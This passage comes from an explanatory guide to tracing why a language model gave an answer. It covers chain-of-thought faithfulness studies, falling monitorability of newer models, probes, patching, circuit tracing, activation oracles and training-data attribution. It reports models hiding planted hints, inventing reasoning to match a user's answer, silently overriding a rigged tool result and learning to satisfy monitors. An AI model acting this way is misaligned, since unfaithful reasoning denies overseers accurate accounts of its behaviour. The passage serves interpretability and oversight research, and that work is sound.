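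Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference to how often they reported hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they were also counted as reporting hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. The true rate of false reports may be lower, since Mehta counted any response with words such as "hint" or "metadata", which might include "I see no hints here". Even so, a leading question is a poor way to investigate an answer, because a user who asks "Did you rely on passage 4?" may get a yes even if the system didn't rely on it.

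### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a system that doesn't mention them might still report its ordinary reasons accurately. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompt. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare two things in opposite orders, such as which of two films came out later. Answering yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, is a contradiction.

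In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and the reason it gave was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these runs, it gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a consistent model would apply the same one to both questions.

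The researchers collected ten responses to each question from 15 models. They flagged a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. Reasoning models generally had lower rates, though allowing Claude to think for longer raised its rate slightly. It had often declined to answer for lack of information when its thinking was limited, but with more thinking it made up reasons to answer yes or no.

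Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that these models lean towards an answer because of the form of the question and then write reasons to fit. They support this with probes that partly predicted the lean before the reasoning began. Alternatively, rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls. In the typical model, about half the flagged pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Faulty recall could account for many of these, but not for the roughly 18% in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

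Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. Stricter filtering of these questions lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% to the final range, and the researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That could explain the entire result for a model like DeepSeek-R1, but not a rate of 13%. A low rate also doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, since a model can be consistent for reasons it never writes down.

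The method is easy to use on a deployed system because it needs no special access. For example, one could ask whether the Eiffel Tower was completed later than the Brooklyn Bridge, then whether the bridge was completed later than the tower, repeat each question several times, and compare the reasoning.

### What reasoning text would have to do to count as an explanation

Barez and colleagues use these results to argue that reasoning text is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set four requirements:

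- **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite should change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer follows from the stated reasoning and not from some other motive.
- **Completeness:** the text includes every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or legal rules.

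Two of the four conditions, relevance and soundness, are hard to apply as they stand. Relevance has the same difficulty with duplicates as leave-one-out. If the reasoning cites both passage 2 and passage 4 for the year 1889, reversing either step may not change the answer. Soundness seems out of place in a test of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strictly required, because the model may reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

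Their three types of failure are more useful to an investigator, because each leaves the text with a different value.

| Failure | Example | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | A trigonometry prompt includes "the answer is 4", and the model invents arithmetic that ends in 4 | Nothing about the cause; it is actively misleading |
| Silent error correction | The model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment | The answer may be right, but the stated route to it is wrong |
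| Latent shortcut | The model reaches a correct answer partly from a memorised pattern that it doesn't mention | The text is incomplete but not false, and is useful after validation |

A careful reader can find a silent correction in the text. Finding a rationalisation requires changing the input, for example by removing the hint. A latent shortcut may leave no trace in the text, and Barez and colleagues think that only methods that look inside the model can find it.

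To see how far researchers rely on reasoning text, one survey used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, with chain of thought in the abstract. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine, 14 of 37 in autonomous robotics, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The samples from these fields are small, and most of the papers predate much of the evidence against this assumption. The survey covered only research papers, so it doesn't show how often developers of deployed products make the same assumption.

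### Does an omission make the text unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their view, a model computes along many paths at once, and reasoning that omits the hint may still describe steps that led to the answer.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered multi-step questions that came with one of three hints, and when the hint changed the answer, their written reasoning omitted it at least 80% of the time. The researchers then tested the same reasoning in other ways. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. They also trained a model to forget a single step of its reasoning, which could change its answer. For one model, at least half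 of the texts they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let x be the original question and c the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, cₕ the reasoning it then wrote, and p the probability of the hinted answer. The averages over many questions are

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

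indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability of 1887 is 0.02 with the original question and reasoning, 0.10 when only the historian's remark is added, and 0.30 when only the reasoning is replaced. The direct effect is then 0.08 and the indirect effect 0.28, so the remark changes the answer mostly through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions a historian.

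With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every dataset. With a hint in metadata tags, the direct effect was generally larger. The indirect effect is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answers. It is less reassuring for an investigator who wants to know where 1887 came from, because the reasoning would include a real cause of the answer but omit what the investigator needs, which is the cause of the reasoning itself.

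Their remaining argument is weaker. They sampled the reasoning 128 times per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If c of the n samples that follow the hint mention it, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one model with the professor hint, the figure reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time and is merely left out of most samples. But the figure must rise with k whenever the model mentions the hint at all. A model that did so at random in 13% of samples would reach 0.89 at k = 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). They add that the figure hardly rose for the other two hints in the small models, which shows that the kind of hint matters but not what happens in the samples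 that omit it.

Repeated sampling is still useful when the logged reasoning for the 1887 answer contains no convincing reason. An engineer can regenerate the reasoning 16 times from the stored prompt and look for reasons that appear in only some of the samples. These are candidates to test, since a reason in one sample doesn't show what happened in another.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it is dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful, and both teams recommend checking it with other methods.

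### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A stronger defence of reasoning text applies to hard problems. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to use its text as working memory. Barez and colleagues credit this argument to Scott Emmons and others, and accept that on such problems the text may be the computation itself, in a form people can read.

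The evidence is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability, or how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes, does or computes, was consistently lower on harder tasks. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. Perhaps a model that can't solve a problem guesses, and the text doesn't determine the guess. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models solve problems, so part of the benefit of writing more may come from the extra computation rather than the words.

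Most factual questions don't need many steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already had a strong belief about it, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. Models surely have a strong belief about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, so a paragraph of reasoning before "1889" probably changes little. For a question about an obscure tower, the reasoning is more likely to affect the answer, but also more likely to misdescribe why the model gave it. The defence applies better to a system that searches ten times and combines what it finds, because each query is a written step that determines what the model reads next.

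### What newer models leave unwritten

The number of steps that a model must write down isn't fixed, and it appears to be falling. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) reports OpenAI's study of the causes. Its two indirect measures are how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and controllability, which is how far a model can control what its reasoning text contains.

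Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted ordinary text better after their initial training, did more without written reasoning. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. This is awkward for developers because lower perplexity is one of their main goals. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles further evidence of the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish theirs.

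GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, may be an example of the architectural changes. The Information reported that it is a looped transformer, as draganover notes. Such a model runs the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more sequential steps without writing them out. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models on the company's standard tests, meaning that when it misbehaves, its reasoning contains less evidence of the misbehavior. This drop is consistent with the report of looping but doesn't show that looping caused it.

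Outside testers see a similar trend. In tests before release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

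These tests mostly concern agents that do something harmful, while someone investigating the 1887 answer is probably looking for a misread passage. A model has no obvious incentive to leave that out of its reasoning. But if it can resolve the conflict between passages 2 and 3 without writing anything, the log won't show how. The hint experiments on models from 2025 may therefore overstate what a reader can learn from the newest ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had already warned that written reasoning could be a fragile source of information, though it found that reading it can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

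### Training for informative reasoning

Developers could try to reverse the trend through training, for example by teaching models to mention what influences them. Arcuschin and colleagues report that one such method, verbalization fine-tuning, cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the test cases closely resembled the training data, so the models may not mention influences that nobody planted.

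A proposal from October 2026 doesn't specify what the model should mention. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information. For a given question, with reasoning C and output Y, it is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) the uncertainty that remains, on average, after reading the reasoning. If a model answers 1887 half the time and 1889 the other half, H(Y) is 1 bit. Reasoning that always reveals which answer will follow has a mutual information of 1 bit, and reasoning that reads the same in both cases has 0.

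The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor. Avoiding a monitor matters because a model trained to satisfy one may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor through other training, and it made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. In models without that other training, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

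For explaining answers, the limits of the measure matter more than these results. Earlier work by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may be unable to extract the information in the text. A text can also predict an answer without explaining it. The text "the year is 1887" predicts the answer perfectly but gives no reason for it. A detailed argument for 1887 that omits the historian's remark behind the answer predicts it equally well, but does not give the actual reason. Training of this kind could therefore make reasoning text better at predicting the model's answer without making it explain the answer more fully.

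### How to read a reasoning text

Suppose the log for the 1887 complaint contains this reasoning: "Passage 3 says that work began in January 1887. Passage 2 mentions March 1889, which is probably the opening. So the tower was completed in 1887." An investigator could proceed as follows.

1. Establish whether this is the full reasoning, a summary or a self-explanation. A summary or a self-explanation can suggest what to test, but it was never part of the computation.
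2. Check that the reasoning leads to the answer. If it had concluded 1889 and the answer still gave 1887, something outside the text would have decided the matter.
3. Compare each factual statement with the stored prompt. Passage 2 gives March 1889 as the date the builders finished, so the step about the opening is an error.
4. Turn each stated reason into a prediction and test it. If the start date in passage 3 misled the model, removing that passage should make 1887 much rarer over repeated runs.
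5. Generate the reasoning again several times, and ask the question in a reversed form. Reasons that change while the answer stays the same are less likely to be what produced it.

A stated reason supports some conclusions without further testing. The dates in this text match the passages, including the month, so the model very probably read them there, although for a famous building it might have recalled them. The error in the second sentence is a good reason to distrust the answer, even if it didn't cause the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly recommend using reasoning text to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. The text doesn't show that the misreading caused the answer, because the model could have chosen 1887 first and then explained passage 2 away. Only the test in step 4 can help distinguish these two possibilities.

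The absence of a reason from the model's reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose the user said earlier in the conversation that the tower "went up in a few months", and this remark doesn't appear in the reasoning. Before reading the reasoning, the investigator puts the probability that the remark swayed the answer at 50%. If such influences appear in the reasoning 25% of the time when they matter and never when they don't, the remark's absence lowers the probability only to 43% (0.375 / 0.875). If they appear 90% of the time when they matter, its absence lowers the probability to 9% (0.05 / 0.55).

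Those two rates are close to the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but those figures come from hints planted in multiple-choice exams. An operator who wants to treat a model's failure to mention an influence as evidence that it had no effect has to measure the rate on their own system, using influences like the one they suspect. Without that measurement, the investigator should assume that the remark may have mattered, delete it from the stored prompt, and count how often the model still answers 1887.

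## Looking inside the model and in its training data

An engineer can delete a passage or a user's remark from the prompt but not what the model learned in training, and the reasoning text may omit a shortcut the model used. An investigator with the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. With the training data as well, the investigator may be able to find the documents behind an answer the model gave from memory.

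Most complaints don't justify looking inside the model. If 1887 disappears from the answer when the engineer removes passage 3, the engineer knows enough to fix the system without knowing what happened inside the model. Looking inside makes more sense when a fault keeps coming back or could do serious harm, and tests on the prompt can't identify its cause. Running a trained probe takes almost no extra computation, while tracing one short answer through a model can take an expert hours.

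### Reading one property with a probe

Suppose an operator wants to train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell which answers come from memory.

1. Collect a thousand or so questions whose answers contain a number, and run value substitution on each. Label each question "memory" or "passages" according to the result.
2. Run the original prompts and save the activations at one layer, at the last token before the number. This gives a vector h for each question.
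3. Fit a logistic regression, p(memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w holds one weight for each number in h and b is a constant.
4. Test the probe on questions about subjects that were not in the training set.
5. For a new answer, save h at the same place and compute p(memory).

The last step is cheap enough to run on live traffic.

A high score in step 4 would show that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses this information. A probe could probably detect that passage 2 mentions 1889 because the model has processed the passage, even if the answer came from memory. The memory probe might also have learned to recognise questions about famous subjects, which models can more easily answer from memory. It would then mislabel an Eiffel Tower answer that the model had copied from a passage. A stronger test is to shift the activations in the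 direction of w while the model runs and see whether it switches from the passages to its memory.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching directly tests what causes a model's output. Van Dort and Heuss used it to find the components that determine whether a model cites, and it can also test where a date came from. The engineer needs two runs that differ in one respect, such as the date in passages 2 and 4, which is 1889 in one run and 1893 in the other. The engineer then measures log p(1889) − log p(1893), which is positive when the model gives 1889 the higher probability.

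In an invented example, this outcome is 6 in the first run and −4 in the second. The engineer repeats the first run but replaces the activations at the year in passage 2 with those from the second run. If the outcome falls from 6 to 1, the patch has produced (6 − 1) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.5 of the full difference between the runs. The year in passage 2 therefore affects the answer, and passage 4 probably accounts for much of the rest. Repeating the patch at each layer would show roughly where the model moves the date from the passage to the end of the prompt, because the patch stops having an effect after that point.

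Editing the text of passage 2 alone would show much the same influence for less work. Patching is worth the extra work when the engineer wants to know which part of the model carries the information. Patching also doesn't solve the problem of backup. If the second run had no dates in its passages, patching from it might change almost nothing, because the model could recall 1889 by itself.

### Signs of memory inside the model

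Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for traces of memory in cases where the passage and the model's training agree. They ran nine open models with and without a passage and measured, at several layers, how far the passage shifted the last token's activations in a fixed direction. A classifier then used these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the passage's text.

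This is not quite what an investigator wants to know. The models have surely seen many texts that date the Eiffel Tower, and a model that has seen passage 2 may still copy the year from it. Yu and colleagues say that their method can't certify the source of any single answer.

The signal may also partly reflect differences between the datasets, such as the age of the text. Their main test took its training passages from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so a classifier could do well by detecting newer material. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUROC by no more than 0.06, so topic differences alone don't explain the result, but passages on similar topics can still differ in age. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUROC fell to 0.48–0.55, no better than chance. They attribute this to how MIMIR separates its two groups, but it could also mean that the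 classifier depends more on differences between datasets than on memory.

Their experiments suggest that patching results can be misleading. When they replaced the last token's activations at one layer with those from the run without the passage, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01. Adding random noise to layer 28 of a Llama model lowered it by 0.001, while adding noise to layers 25 to 31 together lowered it by 0.021. Both drops are small, but they fit the idea that several layers carry the same information and later ones can restore what a single patch removes. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. A large effect can also be misleading. Noise in the first eight or so layers lowered the AUROC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models they tested, probably because it damages all later computation.

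### Tracing a circuit

Patching works best when the investigator already has a guess to test, while circuit tracing is meant to reveal intermediate steps that nobody guessed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper.

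The layers of a language model contain neurons, units that each compute one number. Researchers have usually thought that a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model. An attribution graph then shows which of its features strengthened or weakened which others, from the words of the prompt to the next token.

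The replacement is imperfect, so each graph also contains error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, which the researchers test by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Their simplest case is a two-step factual question. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model wrote "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so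 the model was using a memorised shortcut as well. A complete explanation would include both the intermediate step and the shortcut.

The second case concerns when a model declines to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features that suppressed it. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport.

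The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The familiar name probably activated these features, which kept the model from declining even though it couldn't correctly name one of his papers. But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the activations they replaced.

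In the third case, the model added 36 and 59, and its explanation was that it had carried digits. In the graph, one path estimated the sum at about 92. A second combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", using something like a memorised addition table. Together the two paths gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes. Carrying digits is how people add, so the model's explanation would convince almost any reader who couldn't see the graph.

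These cases are successes, but the researchers say the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Anthropic says that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

A RAG prompt is harder than any of these because it runs to hundreds or thousands of words, and the investigator often wants to know why the model drew on one passage over another. That depends largely on attention, which the original method takes as given. An investigator who wants to know whether 1889 came from passage 2 or passage 4 would learn more, and much faster, by putting a different year in each.

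### Turning activations into words

Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained further to answer questions about activations it receives as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model, which many operators can afford.

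Researchers tested the oracles on models with a known secret. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle usually failed to name the word, but its 21% success rate was a large improvement over the 4% achieved by the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles still often hallucinate. They also describe an interpretation problem called text inversion, in which an oracle roughly reconstructs the text from the activations and bases its answer on that. Asked why the model wrote 1889, it might reconstruct passage 2 and reply that the passage gives the date. Any reader of the prompt could have made the same guess, so the reply would provide no new information about the model. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles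 on questions about what the model would write next that were hard to answer from the text so far.

Negative answers deserve equal suspicion, because oracles built on the Qwen models tended to answer "no" to everything. On one test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time, yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated positive and negative cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. For a single well-defined property, a probe is probably the better choice, since Bauer and colleagues found that oracles with extra training on narrow tasks did no better than simple linear probes.

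Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns an activation vector h into a written description z. The second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, giving R(z). Training minimises the average of

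‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

One of their cases resembles a conflict between a passage and memory. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the question. An investigator would want to detect the same behavior in a RAG system that ignores its passages and answers from memory.

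The descriptions themselves contain many false statements, so the researchers rely on several checks.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edit the description, rebuild the activations from it and see whether the model's output follows | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Compare with another method | An attribution graph agreed in the 491 case |
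| See whether a statement recurs at neighbouring tokens | Recurring statements were more often true |
| Delete a statement and see whether the rebuilt vector gets worse | True statements mattered more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single statement |
| Ask an activation oracle ten times and keep only answers that at least eight samples share | Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy on a secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept answers for only 19.4% of the items |

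The first check is the strongest because it changes the model's behaviour. The last is easy to apply, but comparing samples for agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time.

A good reconstruction, however, is weak evidence that the description is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started one autoencoder from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The autoencoder started from false descriptions had presumably learned which false statements go with which activations, or relied on the few accurate details, such as the last word of the text. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and even the normal autoencoder was right only 7.6% of the time. The paper reports much better figures for Anthropic's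 system on Opus 4.6, where 64% of statements about the general theme were plausible, but only 24% of statements about details, which include dates. If a description indicates that the model is representing "1889", that is therefore a reason to run a test, and shouldn't appear in a report as a finding.

### Comparing reasoning text with the computation

Circuit tracing can occasionally catch invented reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 as the final answer. Claude can't compute that cosine by itself, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. In the traced graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer, and when the researchers suppressed the features involved, the model moved away from 0.8. However, they knew what they were looking for, and nobody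 can trace every answer by hand.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried in October 2026 to automate the comparison. Their system, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation will lead the model to write. For each layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix

J(ℓ) = average of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t, L is the last layer, and the sum covers t and every later token t′. The matrix measures how much a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, on average over ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) translates it into the terms of the last layer, and the model's usual output step then turns it into probabilities for words.

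VERITAS divides a piece of reasoning into five parts and applies the lens at each layer. It compares pairs of faithful and unfaithful texts about the same question to find words that are more strongly present during faithful reasoning, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A logistic regression then classifies new texts by where these words appear and how their strength changes. Across five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts) of 0.749 using Qwen3 and 0.737 using Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternative for each model. Language models that judged only the text did little better than chance, but these were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

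The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues ran the texts through Qwen3 or Llama and read the activations there, although other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of them. VERITAS therefore mostly detected how a second model processes faithful and unfaithful writing, rather than the computation that had produced the answer. That could still be useful, especially to someone without access to the original model, but it is different from what the title describes.

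An accuracy of 0.74 is also too low to determine whether a particular reasoning text is unfaithful. If 10 of 100 texts are unfaithful and the detector is right 74% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful texts, it will flag about 7 of the 10 unfaithful texts and 23 of the 90 faithful ones. An operator could use the detector to choose texts for closer examination, as long as somebody then tests the stated reasons.

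### From memory to training documents

If the model answers 1889 without being given any passages, the answer must come from training, and an investigator may want to know which documents it came from. Activations can sometimes suggest where to look. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to a question in English. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker from early in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the reply.

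That search started from a good guess about an odd fault. Influence functions are a more general method, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. The aim is to estimate how the answer would change if the developers removed one document and trained the model again, without doing so. For a document z, the influence on an answer is

influence(z) = ∇log p(answer | question)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

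Each gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer or the document more likely. If the two directions agree, learning the document also makes the answer more likely, and the influence is positive. H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change, and its inverse emphasizes directions in which the error curves less. With n training documents, removing z should change the log-probability of the answer by about −influence(z) / n.

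For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated it by treating layers separately and building each layer's part of H from much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They still had to compute a gradient for every document they considered, so for some questions they used text matching to narrow the search. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that each document has a small, smooth effect, and neither assumption is quite true of a large language model.

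Even a perfect estimate of each training document's influence would often explain little. Thousands of documents almost certainly give the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. This is the same leave-one-out problem as with passages 2 and 4, but on a much larger scale. Influence functions should be more informative about a rare error, such as a wrong date that appears in only three documents.

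OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a much simpler approach. It searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with the answer:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear exactly in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest words, since a common phrase would match too much.
3. Retrieve documents that contain them and put those most relevant to the whole answer first.

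OLMoTrace uses an index of the training data to search trillions of tokens in seconds for text that matches a model's output. If the model wrote "The Eiffel Tower was completed in March 1889", OLMoTrace would probably return pages with very similar sentences. Matches for "1889" alone would be useless.

A matching document need not have caused the answer. The model could have learned the date from many other pages, some in French and some with the date in a table, and the match would look the same even if the matching page had no effect on the weights. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, text matching finds documents that may corroborate an answer, while influence functions estimate which documents contributed to it. Tyler Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that their gradient-based method was best at finding documents that influenced a model's factual answers, but an ordinary keyword search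 was better at finding documents that stated the fact. A missing match also proves little, because a model can learn a fact in one wording and write it in another.

OLMoTrace is still better than influence functions for checking whether the model has repeated someone's text and for finding a source that a reader can judge. Influence functions are worth computing mainly for a developer who is deciding whether to remove or correct training data. Even then, the convincing test is to train a smaller model with and without the suspect documents.

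Outsiders can rarely look inside a closed model or search its training data. Influence functions require both the weights and the training data, and text matching requires the data. Commercial developers seldom publish their training data, and many companies that release a model's weights keep the data private. An outsider can search public collections of web pages, but can't tell whether a developer included a particular page, filtered it out or trained on it many times. In most investigations, the most one can do is run the question without passages and show that the model can produce the answer from its training alone.

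## Testing whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning

By this stage an investigator usually has a candidate explanation, such as "the model took 1889 from passages 2 and 4". It may come from attribution scores, the model's reasoning text or a description of its activations, any of which can be wrong. To test the explanation, the investigator predicts what else should happen if it is right, then checks the prediction. Some tests need only a few extra runs of the model and others change its weights, so it makes sense to start with the ones that take less work.

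### Removing the evidence, then keeping only the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that are still the usual starting point. Comprehensiveness measures whether the explanation includes everything the model relied on, and sufficiency measures whether what it includes is enough. If p(x) is the probability of the original answer given the full input x, and r is the part of the input that the explanation names, then

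comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The table applies both measures to the smaller model from the attribution example, using invented probabilities. The question and instructions stay in place throughout.

| Explanation: the answer came from | Probability of 1889 without these passages | Probability with only these passages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
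|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages 2 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 |
| Passage 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Passages 1 and 5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| All five passages | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

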